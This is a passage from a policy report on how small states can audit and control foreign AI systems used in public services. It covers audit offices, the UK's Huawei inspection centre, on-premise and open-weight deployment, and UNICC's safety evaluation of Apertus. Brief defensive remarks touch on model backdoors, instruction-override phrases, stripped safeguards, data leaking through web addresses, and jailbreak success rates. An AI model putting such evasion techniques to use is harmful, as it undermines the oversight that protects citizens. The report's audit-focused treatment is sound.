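The ministry should ask for the full SOC 2 report, which vendors usually share under a confidentiality agreement, instead of accepting a logo on a website. It should look for tests the vendor failed, subcontractors the report excludes (often the cloud host) and controls the customer has to operate itself. For ISO/IEC 42001, it should ask for the certificate's exact scope and the "statement of applicability", which lists the controls the vendor uses and its reasons for omitting others. A lawyer or an accountant can read these documents.

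Ordinary security audits are well established, and some leading AI developers already undergo them. According to Brundage and colleagues, reviews of dangers specific to AI, such as the theft of a model's weights or attacks that manipulate it through its inputs, are far less developed.

### The state's own audit office

Nearly every country has a supreme audit institution, which checks how the government spends money and reports to parliament. Its staff may know nothing about neural networks, but they usually have legal power to demand documents from ministries, which no private evaluator has. In Albania, the audit office could ask AKSHI for Diella's system prompt, logs, fine-tuning examples and contracts. The agency that built the system would then at least not be its only examiner. The audit office would have no such power over OpenAI or Microsoft unless a contract granted it.

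Some audit offices have already examined their governments' use of AI. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine algorithms that Dutch public bodies were using and found that six did not meet basic requirements. Norway's office has audited the use of AI across the country's central government.

The largest joint effort so far is the *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) by EUROSAI, the European organisation of supreme audit institutions. Twelve countries' audit offices took part (Albania, Estonia, France, Israel, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, North Macedonia, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Switzerland), and Israel's coordinated the work. In a parallel audit, each office examines its own government, but all ask the same questions so that they can compare the answers.

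The offices began in May 2024 by voting on what to examine, and settled on nine topics: national strategy, budgets, regulatory guidelines, infrastructure, information security, digital maturity, government projects, staff, and local-language technology. They turned these into 92 questions, each needing a yes or no, a number, or a written answer. To compare the written answers, the coordinators grouped them under common terms. The offices also held ten meetings, which included lectures and introductions to AI tools for auditors.

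All twelve countries reported a shortage of AI experts and relied on outside providers for some of their computing infrastructure. Many also lacked researchers. Most were developing technology for their own languages, but usually with outside suppliers. EUROSAI warns that this may create long-term dependence and recommends that governments make vendors clearly responsible for maintenance, monitoring, documentation and updates.

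All twelve countries had a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published guidelines, and fewer than half had a clearly defined AI budget. Many governments reported that AI had made them more productive, but they did not consistently monitor their projects. They also tended to measure efficiency more than service quality or model performance, so a ministry could report that a chatbot had shortened its queues without knowing how many citizens the chatbot had misinformed.

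The audit examined how well governments had prepared for AI. The offices did not test any models, so the findings are not evidence that a particular Albanian or Latvian system works. The answers are also uneven, because the offices have different powers and some could not get a response to every question. Still, the shortage of experts appears in countries as different as France and North Macedonia, which suggests that even a fairly large state will struggle to staff its own audit team.

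### Sharing an audit

Small states can afford experts mainly by pooling resources. The cheapest way to do this is to reuse other people's methods. EUROSAI publishes its full list of questions, which any audit office can put to its own government. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Britain have also published a free guide for public auditors on auditing machine-learning systems.

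The Digital Forum of Small States offers more general help. Singapore set it up in 2022 within the Forum of Small States, a group of more than 100 countries at the United Nations. Singapore and Rwanda led the work on its *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024), which collects members' experience of AI policy, skills and governance. The playbook is a guide for policymakers and does not set up a joint audit team. But many of the forum's members buy from the same few vendors, so it would be a natural place to find partners for an audit.

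The national AI institutes cooperate more closely on technical work. Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States set up an informal network in 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. All of them except the United States took part in a joint test of AI agents announced in July 2025. In an earlier exercise led by Singapore, members tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili.

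Albania, Rwanda and Chile were not among the founding members. Singapore and Kenya's membership suggests that a country doesn't have to be large or rich to take part, but a member needs technical staff to contribute. Non-members can reuse the published methods and some of the results. For example, a Rwandan team could adapt the procedure for translating and grading test questions to Kinyarwanda, but it could not reuse the Swahili scores, because a model may handle one language much better than the other.

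Several states could also commission an audit together. If ten shared an AAL-1 audit at the upper estimate of $600,000, each would pay $60,000. The evaluator would examine the model and the vendor's records once for the whole group, and each state would test its own application with its own caseworkers and secret questions. The vendor would also find it harder to refuse ten customers asking for the same access than one.

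The states would have to agree in advance which questions to ask, who may read the full report and how much they may publish. They should also use the same dated version of the model from the same host, as far as they can, because the audit may not apply to a member whose service differs. They would need to work much faster than the European audit offices, which took 22 months from their first meeting to publication. An audit at that pace could end after the vendor had retired the model. A standing group with an evaluator already under contract could start as soon as a new version appeared.

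## What did governments learn from inspecting foreign telecom equipment?

From 2010, a team of inspectors in Banbury, Oxfordshire, examined the equipment that the Chinese company Huawei sold to British phone and internet companies. The team could read Huawei's source code, and an official board published yearly reports on the team's work from 2015 to 2021. The inspectors had more access, money and expertise than a small state could expect to have when auditing an AI model, but they still could not answer some of the government's most important questions.

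### An inspection centre that the vendor owned

Huawei became an important supplier in Britain after BT chose it for a major network upgrade in the mid-2000s. Other phone companies followed, and the government negotiated safeguards with Huawei. The main one was the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in November 2010. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015), Huawei owned and funded the centre and employed its staff. But the staff had to be British nationals with the security clearance that intelligence officers hold, and their first duty was to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later took over supervision of HCSEC.

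In 2013 a parliamentary committee doubted that Huawei's employees could inspect Huawei independently and recommended that GCHQ employ the inspectors instead. The UK National Security Adviser's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) rejected the recommendation. As Huawei employees, the inspectors had full access to the company's code, equipment and design teams. Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of its suppliers would have hindered outsiders, and taxpayers might have become liable if GCHQ had intervened between Huawei and its customers.

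The government tightened its supervision instead. From early 2014 an Oversight Board met about four times a year, chaired by a senior GCHQ official, with a Huawei executive as deputy and members from government and the phone companies. Each year the government paid the accounting firm Ernst & Young to check whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the centre's budget, hiring or reports. For 2019 the auditors found that Huawei had been late in meeting 5 of 30 requests for hardware and 3 of 27 for software. In three cases, all of low impact, Huawei had also received a report before the NCSC or the phone companies did.

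Huawei paid for the inspections, but the NCSC had the final say on what the inspectors examined. However, the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) warns that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom in practice.

The centre grew slowly, as figures from the board's reports show.

| Year | Staff around year end | Products tested on their own | Tests in a copy of a phone company's network |
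|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 25 | 5 | 4 |
| 2015 | 30 | 10 | 4 |
| 2018 | 38 | 39 | 3 |
| 2019 | 39 | 42 | 4 |
| 2020 | 39 | 24 | 5 |

The pandemic caused the drop in 2020. By then the aim was to examine every relevant product at least once every two years.

The centre had more trouble finding staff than money. Huawei raised its budget by 60% in 2018, partly to cover a move to a larger building. If each of the 39 employees cost £100,000 a year, including overheads, the staff would have cost about £4 million. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016* (2016) records 359 applications between April and December 2015, which led to 12 offers and nine acceptances. One of the nine withdrew before starting. New recruits then typically waited six months for their clearance. A country with a tenth of Britain's population would struggle to fill such a centre even if a vendor paid all the salaries.

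### Was the inspected code the installed code?

Programmers write software as source code, which other programmers can read. In a step called the build, tools turn the source code into a binary, a file of machine instructions that a device can run but people can hardly read. The inspectors in Banbury read source code, but the phone companies installed binaries. If Huawei had sent the inspectors source code other than what it used for the binaries, or if something had changed during the build, the inspectors would have reviewed different software from what the phone companies installed.

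To rule this out, the inspectors tried to prove binary equivalence:

1. Huawei gives the inspectors the complete source code of a product, along with the tools and settings for building it.
2. The inspectors build the binary themselves.
3. They compare the result with the binary that Huawei released to its customers. The two don't have to be identical, because a build can insert harmless details such as the time, but the inspectors must be able to explain any difference.
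4. They check that the phone companies have installed the same released binary.

The centre first tried this in 2011 and could not get past the first step. Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for the features that British companies had bought, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020), so the inspectors worked from incomplete code for several years. Huawei agreed in December 2016 to supply all the code. When the new deliveries arrived in 2017, every package contained more code than before, according to the board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018).

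Building the binaries was even harder. Huawei and the inspectors chose four products for a trial and, after a lot of work, could reliably rebuild one of them, a piece of broadband equipment. British companies could not install that version because it depended on other software versions their networks did not have.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) traces the trouble to the way Huawei built its software. Its build computers still held material from earlier builds. Some of its tools were long out of date and could produce different binaries from the same source code. Components with the same version number contained different code. The inspectors had described many of these problems in 2016, but Huawei had rejected their findings. The board doubted that the work on binary equivalence was worth continuing until Huawei had rebuilt its whole build process.

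By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight builds. Huawei still had to prepare each one as a special project for Britain, so the NCSC doubted that this progress would last. Huawei promised that, from December 2020, it would supply binaries that the inspectors could verify for every official release of its network products in Britain. The public can't tell whether it kept this promise, because the government stopped publishing the board's reports after 2021. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*, citing the Telegraph, attributes that decision to Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary.

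Huawei also sold slightly different software to different customers. In 2019 four British operators were using five versions of the same 5G base station, and the inspectors had to analyse each one. Huawei said all five belonged to a global product line, but the board had no evidence of this, so the inspectors could not rely on other countries' analyses. A small state hoping to rely on Britain's analyses would have faced the same problem.

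### What the inspectors found

In its first two reports, the board advised that Britain had sufficiently dealt with any risks Huawei's equipment posed to national security. In 2018 it lowered its verdict to "limited assurance", mainly because the inspectors could not match the code they had read to the binaries in use, and because Huawei relied on an outside company's operating system that would soon lose normal support.

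The 2019 report repeated that verdict and described "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and cyber security. *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), a summary by the law firm Skadden, called the report the most detailed public statement of concern about Huawei's security that any national government had made.

Much of the evidence came from two versions of the software for a 4G base station. The older one contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four versions, as well as 304 partial copies. The newer one had only six complete copies, but it appeared to contain code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006. When somebody finds a flaw in such a library, the vendor has to replace every copy, and Huawei had no good way of knowing where all the copies were.

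The inspectors also counted how often the software used functions that can overwrite the wrong part of a device's memory, a flaw attackers often exploit to take control. Huawei's own rules banned these functions, but they made up between 9% and 22% of the calls, depending on the type of function. Some developers had written definitions that gave banned functions the names of safe ones, so a search of the code for banned names would have missed them. The HCSEC Oversight Board thought that some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

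"Limited assurance" meant that the board could not promise that Britain could manage the risks in the long term. It could give even this limited assurance only because the inspectors already knew the existing equipment's faults fairly well. They could infer little from one product about others they had not yet examined, because Huawei's teams worked in different ways.

In 2019 the inspectors found a vulnerability so serious that the authorities delayed giving Huawei the full details until phone companies could protect their networks. The HCSEC Oversight Board reserved this treatment for flaws of "national significance". The board's report also describes critical flaws in broadband equipment that forced operators to take extraordinary measures, which may be the same case. Huawei fixed these flaws on time, but its repair added a command that switched off other protections.

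The NCSC believed that poor engineering, rather than interference by the Chinese state, had caused the defects, and it knew of no attack in Britain that had used them. Poor engineering is the most likely explanation for hundreds of ordinary mistakes, but somebody could still have planted one of them, since a planted flaw can look just like a mistake. The origin of a flaw also makes little difference to a phone company whose network fails, because any attacker who discovers the flaw can use it.

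The old operating system that had worried the oversight board in 2018 took years to deal with. It ran on a very large number of circuit boards across the country, and Huawei took 18 months to start dealing with them. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the phone companies had updated or replaced 17% of the circuit boards. They dealt with another 35% in 2020, while 23% reached the end of their supported life, which left a quarter still to do.

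In 2018 Huawei accepted the criticism of its engineering and promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve it. The board called this "no more than a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities". The board's 2021 report praised Huawei for fixing particular faults but found no overall improvement towards the quality the NCSC expected. In its reply to Capacity's *Try harder, disappointed UK cyber security report tells Huawei*, Huawei quoted only the praise, including the word "remarkable". That word was fair for the work on the circuit boards, which often required visits to remote sites during a pandemic, but not for Huawei's engineering as a whole.

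### Why Britain then removed Huawei from 5G

In January 2020 the British government allowed Huawei a limited role in the country's 5G networks, although it had known about the defects for some time. It kept the company out of the most sensitive parts, capped its share of the rest, and required the NCSC to have a risk-management plan, which included the inspections in Banbury.

In May the United States tightened its sanctions so that foreign factories using American technology could no longer freely make chips to Huawei's designs. Huawei would have to redesign its products around other components. On 14 July the British government told phone companies to buy no new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

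According to the HCSEC Oversight Board, the NCSC believed the American rules would make it harder for the NCSC and the inspectors to provide sufficient assurance for some products. The inspectors had already begun examining modified products in late 2019. They expected to need more hardware expertise, and the board warned that they might therefore have to examine fewer products.

So the faults that the inspectors had found did not directly determine the 2020 decisions, and the board had no input into them. The official reason was that Britain, which had accepted equipment with badly written software that it understood, was less willing to accept new equipment that it might be unable to inspect properly. The government was also under pressure from the US government and from MPs in its own party, and it is hard to say how much the technical advice would have achieved alone.

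The sanctions also delayed some of the inspectors' purchases of testing tools, because the centre was legally part of Huawei's British company, which the United States had put on its trade blacklist in 2019. In November 2020 the centre moved to a separate company that was not on the list. A small state that relies on American tools to inspect Chinese products, or on Chinese tools to inspect American ones, could face the same problem.

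### What states without such a centre did

Huawei built a national data centre in Port Moresby, Papua New Guinea, with a Chinese state loan, and it opened in 2018. Papua New Guinea's cyber security centre later commissioned a review of the data centre with Australian funding. The Australian Financial Review reported in August 2020 that the reviewers had found outdated encryption and firewalls that had reached the end of their supported life two years before the opening. The main switches, which direct traffic inside the data centre, were outside the firewalls, so the security systems would not have detected somebody connecting remotely. The layout also differed from the agreed design. Huawei replied that the project met industry standards and the customer's requirements.

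The reviewers found these faults by comparing the building's network with the plans and looking up the age of its equipment. This didn't require Huawei's source code, and a competent local engineer could have done it before the government accepted the work. The findings showed that spying would have been easy, but they didn't show that anyone had done it. Australia was hardly neutral, since it had recently financed an undersea cable to keep Huawei from building one in the region, but a second engineer can easily confirm faults like these.

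Lithuania tested three Chinese phones itself in 2021. On a Xiaomi phone, its National Cyber Security Centre found a list of 449 terms, including "Free Tibet", and software that could block content containing them. The testers said Xiaomi had switched this function off in Europe but could switch it on remotely. The deputy defence minister advised people to get rid of their Chinese phones. Xiaomi denied censoring its users and said the software managed advertisements. The testers also found that Huawei's app store sent users to other stores, where some of the apps were malicious. Huawei said it did not process users' data outside the phone.

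Germany's federal cyber security office then examined a Xiaomi phone and reported in January 2022 that it had found nothing that required action. The two agencies could agree that a list existed without agreeing that it was dangerous. Still, Lithuania, with fewer than three million people, had found a dormant function that ordinary use of the phone would not have revealed. It could do so because it had a device containing the software in its own laboratory, which a customer of an AI service does not have.

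Phone companies can also use the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS) from their trade association, the GSMA. Auditors check how a manufacturer develops and maintains its products, and laboratories test the products against common security requirements. The manufacturer pays for the audits and tests. Small states benefit because buyers everywhere can use the same results.

In Huawei's own audit, three auditors spent four days in April 2021 examining the process that the company used to develop its 4G and 5G base stations (Araby, Paramatmuni and Jiang, 2021, *NESAS Audit Report*). The inspectors in Banbury, by contrast, had spent years examining the products of that process, and the HCSEC Oversight Board had reported repeated evidence that Huawei did not apply its security rules consistently. Huawei may have improved by 2021, but auditors can examine only procedures and a sample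 of records in four days, which is far too little time to find 70 copies of a library in a base station's code.

The European Union's 5G toolbox, which its member states agreed in January 2020, recommends technical measures such as strict access controls and certification, but it also asks governments to assess the suppliers themselves. Governments should judge how likely a foreign state is to interfere with a supplier by looking at the company's links to its government, its ownership, the laws it must obey at home and whether courts or a parliament can restrain that government. They should also consider whether the supplier can keep delivering, and how good its products and security practices are. Countries may then exclude high-risk suppliers from sensitive parts of the network, and the toolbox advises phone companies not to depend on a single supplier.

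Lawyers and diplomats can do most of this work without examining any equipment, but their answers depend on politics as well as evidence. The toolbox was only a set of recommendations, and by June 2023 just ten member states had used their powers to restrict or exclude high-risk suppliers. Huawei has long objected to judgements based on a supplier's home country and argues that governments should test everyone's products against the same standards. Britain's experience partly supports Huawei's argument, since testing uncovered hundreds of faults. But testing a product can't show what a government might later order the supplier to add in an update.

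### What carries over to AI models

The inspectors could read Huawei's code line by line, count the banned functions and point to the developer's mistake, but nobody can do that with a model's weights. An AI service also includes a lot of ordinary software, such as the portal, the filters and the program that loads the model. A buyer that obtains the source code for this software can inspect it much as the team in Banbury did. Careless engineering in this software can expose citizens' data no matter how good the model is.

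AI buyers also need to know whether the system inspected is the one installed. Their task is easier in one respect, because a model's weights are stored in files. An inspector with access to both copies can confirm within minutes that they are identical, without rebuilding anything. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the buyer has no files to compare and has to use the indirect checks for a changed model.

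Linking a model to the records of how the vendor made it is much harder. The inspectors of Huawei's equipment could at least try to rebuild the binary from the source code. The equivalent for AI would be to train the model again from its data, which would cost many millions of dollars for the strongest models. Even then, the new weights would probably differ, because the training chips work in parallel and small rounding differences add up. A vendor could therefore show an auditor plausible training records that belong to a different model, and the auditor would have no practical way to prove the mismatch.

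The inspectors aimed to examine each product every two years, which would also be too slow for AI, because a vendor may retire a model after one. But the vendor of a hosted model can repair it for all its customers in a day, without sending engineers to thousands of sites. A bad repair would spread a new fault to all of them just as quickly, a larger version of what happened when Huawei's repair disabled other protections.

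Britain's bargaining power will be the hardest thing for a small state to copy. Huawei paid for the centre and opened its code because it wanted to keep selling to some of Europe's largest phone companies. Few AI vendors would do this for Albania or Rwanda alone. But the centre in Banbury also did some work that benefited foreign governments. The HCSEC Oversight Board's first report mentions two active arrangements of this kind, both with Huawei's approval. Small states could propose that an AI vendor pay for one inspection centre, with security-cleared staff from several countries and a joint board that decides what they examine.

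## What changes when the model runs on the state's own machines?

A government can bring an AI model into its own laboratory, as Lithuania did with the Xiaomi phone, but most products that vendors call "sovereign" or "on-premise" won't put the model there.

Vendors may say that a model runs on "the state's own machines" under any of four arrangements. A foreign cloud company may run the model in a data centre in the buyer's country, which it calls a local region. It may set aside separate machines in the country for government customers and run them itself or through a local partner. It may sell a sealed appliance, which is a set of servers kept in a government building with no internet connection. Or the state may download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines.

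| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can read the data | Who can update it or switch it off | What an auditor can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local region | The cloud host | The host, within its contract and its home country's laws | The host and the developer | Black-box access, and documents the vendor agrees to share |
| Vendor-run installation | The vendor or its local partner | Whoever runs the machines | The operator, and the vendor through its updates | Black-box access, and the site and its logs if the contract allows |
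| Sealed appliance | The vendor, in effect: the weights are in the building, but locked | The state | The state installs updates; the vendor can end the licence or stop supplying parts | Black-box access, the logs, and all network traffic |
| Open-weight model | The state | The state | The state | White-box access and all logs, but rarely the training records |

Strictly speaking, only the sealed appliance and the open-weight model are on-premise, because only they run in the buyer's own facilities.

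### What vendors sell

A local cloud region changes the least, because the host still runs the model, handles the requests and decides which version to serve. The host may store data in the chosen country but process requests wherever it has spare capacity, so the contract has to cover both storage and processing. Many small states have no local region, and those that exist may not offer the newest models.

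Google plans to offer more local control by bringing its Gemini models to Google Cloud Dedicated, which local partners operate, according to the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) in *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年*. A partner can keep the system running for up to 12 months without a connection to Google, and can block updates in extreme cases. LeMagIT's *Cloud « souverain »* (2026) names Thales and S3NS among the partners in Europe. In mid-November Google had not yet said when Gemini would be available there.

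Customers of Google Cloud Dedicated can also keep their encryption keys outside Google's infrastructure, which protects stored data. But a question must be decrypted before the model can answer it, so whoever runs the machine could in principle read the question then, unless the hardware prevents this.

Google already sells a cloud with no link to outside networks, the air-gapped Google Distributed Cloud. *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that customers can use Gemini on it to search their own text, audio and video. The update is aimed at organisations such as defence and intelligence agencies.

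By 2025, Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada were licensing commercial models that customers could run on their own machines, while OpenAI and Anthropic sold their flagship models mainly as a service. These offers change quickly, and a vendor that builds a sealed product for a large army may not sell it to a smaller buyer such as Albania. A ministry should ask in writing whether it can buy such a product and which version of the model it would get.

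### Which of the buyer's questions this answers

Under all four arrangements, the office still has to run its test cases to find out whether a ministry's model applies pension rules correctly in Albanian, or whether it treats two regions alike. With a sealed appliance or an open-weight model, it can run as many as the machines can handle, and the vendor never sees the questions.

The arrangements differ more on the other four questions.

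| Question | Local region | Vendor-run installation | Sealed appliance | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where do the data go? | The vendor's word and its auditors' reports | Partly, by inspecting the site | Yes, by monitoring the connections | Yes, by monitoring the connections |
| Is this the model that was tested? | Indirect checks only | Indirect checks, with fewer surprises if the operator can block updates | Very probably, if nobody has installed an update | Yes, by comparing files |
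| Does it contain hidden behaviour? | No answer | No answer | No answer | A partial answer, with specialists |
| Will it be available next year? | The vendor decides | For a limited time after a break with the vendor | Until the licence ends or the hardware fails | Yes, while the hardware works |

A network engineer who knows nothing about machine learning can check where the data go. For a month, the engineer records all traffic leaving the machines and accounts for each connection. A sealed appliance should make no outside connections, but technicians' laptops and the disks that bring in updates also need watching.

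An open-weight model's weights are only numbers and can't send data anywhere, but the software around them can. Some older file formats for weights can also carry commands that run when a program opens the file, so the state should insist on a format that can't, such as safetensors. If the model can browse the web, it could also send out citizens' data inside a web address. The simplest protection is to block all outgoing connections that the service doesn't need.

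To check the version, the programmer computes a hash of the weights on the day of the acceptance test and again each month. This takes one command. The office should do the same for the system prompt, filters and documents.

A frozen model keeps its faults until it is updated. If somebody discovers a phrase that makes the model ignore its instructions, a state with a sealed appliance has to wait for a disk with the fix, while a state that runs an open-weight model has to find the fix and install it itself.

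### Who can use white-box access?

With an open-weight model, the state can run the backdoor scanners and other tools that need the weights. This helps little at first if nobody in the country can run them or interpret the results. But researchers elsewhere can examine the same file, and the state can compare hashes to check whether its copy matches theirs. For example, tests of DeepSeek's published weights apply directly to a ministry that runs those weights unchanged. Small states could not reuse Britain's inspections of Huawei in this way.

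They apply less well once the ministry has fine-tuned the model or compressed it to save memory. An auditor also can't tell from the weights how the developer made them. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. A Swiss public consortium did publish its national model's weights, data and training code. An auditor could search that data for, say, one-sided texts about a border dispute, which is impossible with nearly all leading models.

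### What the machines and the staff cost

A model with a trillion weights (also called parameters), stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes (GB). Many large models use only a small part of their weights for each word, but that part changes from word to word, so all the weights have to sit in the fast memory attached to the AI chips. The server also needs memory for the intermediate results of every conversation in progress.

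Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, has 1.1 trillion weights (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). At one byte per weight, it would fit in the 1,128 GB of fast memory on a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, but the 28 GB left over would be too little for a busy service. A server with eight B200 chips has 1,440 GB, which would leave about 340 GB.

Tunguz writes that the Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would almost fill the memory of two B200 servers, leaving little for processing questions. Storing each weight in half a byte would halve the memory needed, but the office would then have to test the compressed version.

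Suppose a state runs Ergo on one B200 server and keeps a second as a spare and for testing. The prices below are assumed round numbers, and a ministry should replace each with a quote.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | Two at $500,000, replaced after four years | $250,000 |
| Electricity | 14.3 kW each at full load, 40% extra for cooling, $0.15 per kWh | $53,000 |
| Support and spare parts | 10% of the purchase price | $100,000 |
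| Staff | Four engineers at $60,000 | $240,000 |
| Total | | about $640,000 |

Four engineers is a small team for a service that has to keep running through holidays and illness. They have to maintain the servers, the filters and the software that runs the model, and install security patches. People who can do all this can usually earn more in a private company. The table also leaves out the building, the network and backup power.

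At DeepSeek V4 Pro's listed price, a typical pensions question costs about 0.7 cents. For $640,000 the state could buy about 92 million answers a year, or 250,000 a day. It could still buy more than 12,000 a day from a model twenty times as expensive. One pensions office in a small country won't need nearly that many, so owning the machines makes financial sense only if several ministries share them. A single office would be paying mainly for control over its data and the model version it uses.

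Auditors need the machines only briefly. If a chip rents for $5 an hour, eight chips would cost about $13,400 for two weeks. In that time, a university team could examine an open-weight model without any citizens' data leaving the ministry.

Small models cost far less. A model with seventy billion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a single H200 chip, and one with four billion fits on an ordinary desktop computer's graphics card.

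### How much performance the state gives up

Raschka measures how far an open-weight model lags by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached its score on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with an index of its own, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

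These figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison using 17 benchmarks, estimated the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek also suggested a larger gap.

The lag also grows while a model is in use. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in early November. A state that installed it in December 2026 and kept it for a year would end up about 15 months behind. This may not matter much for a chatbot that explains pension forms. The index also doesn't measure answers in Albanian or Kinyarwanda. The lag matters more for programming, or for defending networks against attackers who may have the newest model.

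### The argument over Chinese models

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which makes some governments reluctant to use them. Felix Sieker of the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, says in *What Public AI can contribute to the future of AI-enabled public services* (Plantera) that the only leading open models European administrations can rely on are Chinese, and that this is not ideal.

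In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees argued against Chinese open-weight models in a joint report, which the House Homeland Security Committee published. They compare the models with Huawei's equipment, which they describe as cheap, good enough and already widespread by the time Washington reacted. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to replace Huawei's and ZTE's equipment in American networks. The chairmen argue that a model is harder to trace than a radio mast because anyone can download it, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and requiring a list of the AI components in a product.

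The report combines several dangers that a small buyer should consider separately. One is that data will reach China. The committees concede that running the models on American servers substantially reduces this risk, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb, for instance, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. The same reasoning applies to models run on a server in Tirana.

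Another danger is misuse. The chairmen warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model for a few thousand dollars, and that an attacker used a tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into South Korean banks. Misuse is a serious problem, but a pensions office doesn't add to it by using DeepSeek, since criminals can download the model anyway.

It is harder to judge how far running a model locally reduces dependence on its supplier. The delivery company DoorDash told the committees that it might need six months to replace one Chinese model built into a larger system. But a supplier cannot withdraw weights that a customer has already downloaded, whereas OpenAI can retire the model behind Albania's Diella. Access to later versions is less certain. The chairmen point to new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and to reports that Beijing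 has considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Xi Jinping called for both openness and control in a speech in July, and *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that the Chinese government has not decided how to balance them.

The remaining concern is hidden behaviour. The chairmen's case is strongest here, because nobody can rule it out even with the weights. But that is also true of closed American models, whose weights outsiders can't inspect.

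*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), published in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted industry experts who called the investigation politically driven and said it would raise American companies' costs. Neither Global Times nor the chairmen are neutral, since the newspaper belongs to the Communist Party's publishing group and the chairmen want American companies to win this market. Washington has also debated a ban on open models and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

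The chairmen complained that the United States had no competitive open alternative. Eleven days later Amazon released Ergo. A government that distrusts Chinese models can now choose an American one if it accepts about three more months' lag, but it would then depend on an American company for the next version. Sieker also mentions ALIA, an open model from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, and says most governments have not yet tried such alternatives.

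### What happened when a UN agency tried it

The United Nations International Computing Centre (UNICC), which provides computing services to UN bodies, built a system that answers questions about World Bank documents. UNICC chose Apertus, the Swiss national model, partly because it could run the model under its own control. The system searches the documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question.

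UNICC tested the system with EPFL, a Swiss technical university, before releasing it to the public. *Safety Evaluation of an Institutional LLM-RAG Deployment* (Dandapani, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) compares Apertus with OpenAI's GPT-5 on the same questions, using the same search system for both.

| Test | Apertus | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about a fact in one document (189 questions) | 69% | 85% |
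| Correct answers to questions that often combined several passages (136) | 59% | 86% |
| Declined to answer unrelated trivia (200) | 35% | 87% |
| Declined on-topic questions that the documents can't answer (496) | 23% | 72% |
| Corrected a false claim in the question (110) | 7% | 18% |

Many of Apertus's mistakes would be hard for an official to spot. When asked about aid to three African countries, it assigned real amounts from the documents to the wrong countries. When asked about a Nigerian livestock project that the documents don't cover, it described a different project and cited a genuine source. Both models did badly on questions that contained false claims, so an office using either one should expect poor answers when citizens have misunderstood a rule.

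In a standard test, 32% of harmful requests to Apertus succeeded when the model ran alone, and 2% succeeded when it ran inside UNICC's system with its controls. But the official grading program failed on nearly half of the answers, and a second grader put the figure at 13%. Apertus's developers leave much of this protection to whoever deploys the model. A state that runs its own model has to build and test such controls itself.

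Dandapani and colleagues attribute the gaps to immature controls around Apertus, not to the model itself. This is only partly convincing, because both models used the same search system. Still, their main remedy takes few resources, since the system only has to check whether the passages it found contain an answer before the model writes one.

The paper calls the evaluation independent, but it was not a third-party audit, because UNICC built the system and EPFL helped develop Apertus. The unflattering results still make it more credible than most reports of this kind. EPFL (2026) says other public bodies can adapt the method, and the code is public. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and Apertus was never among the strongest open models. The table therefore measures what a state loses by choosing Apertus in particular, and a state that ran Ergo or Kimi might lose much less.

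Norway has tried a still smaller model, the National Library's Borealis, which has four billion weights. *Safety evaluation of language models for Norwegian deployment*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared it with four other models on 36 Norwegian scenarios about matters such as health care, law and public services. It also varied the numerical precision, which matters to anyone short of memory because a model needs less at lower precision. A model that made no mistakes on 36 scenarios could still have a true failure rate of about 8%, but a small team can write that many in a week.

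*UN agency tests alternative to major cloud giants* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the UN's development agency, UNDP, and the Swiss foundation DFINITY announced trials of AI applications in five countries that want more control over their data and computing. UNDP will judge the trials on factors such as cost, ease of use and whether officials think the technology is worth expanding. Officials may like a system that gives wrong answers, so a participating government should add a test of accuracy before the trial begins. The trials may also fail to lead to lasting use. The UN counted more than 700 AI pilots in 2024–2025, and one person told Devex that "very few" come to fruition.

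## What did governments learn from buying foreign voting machines?

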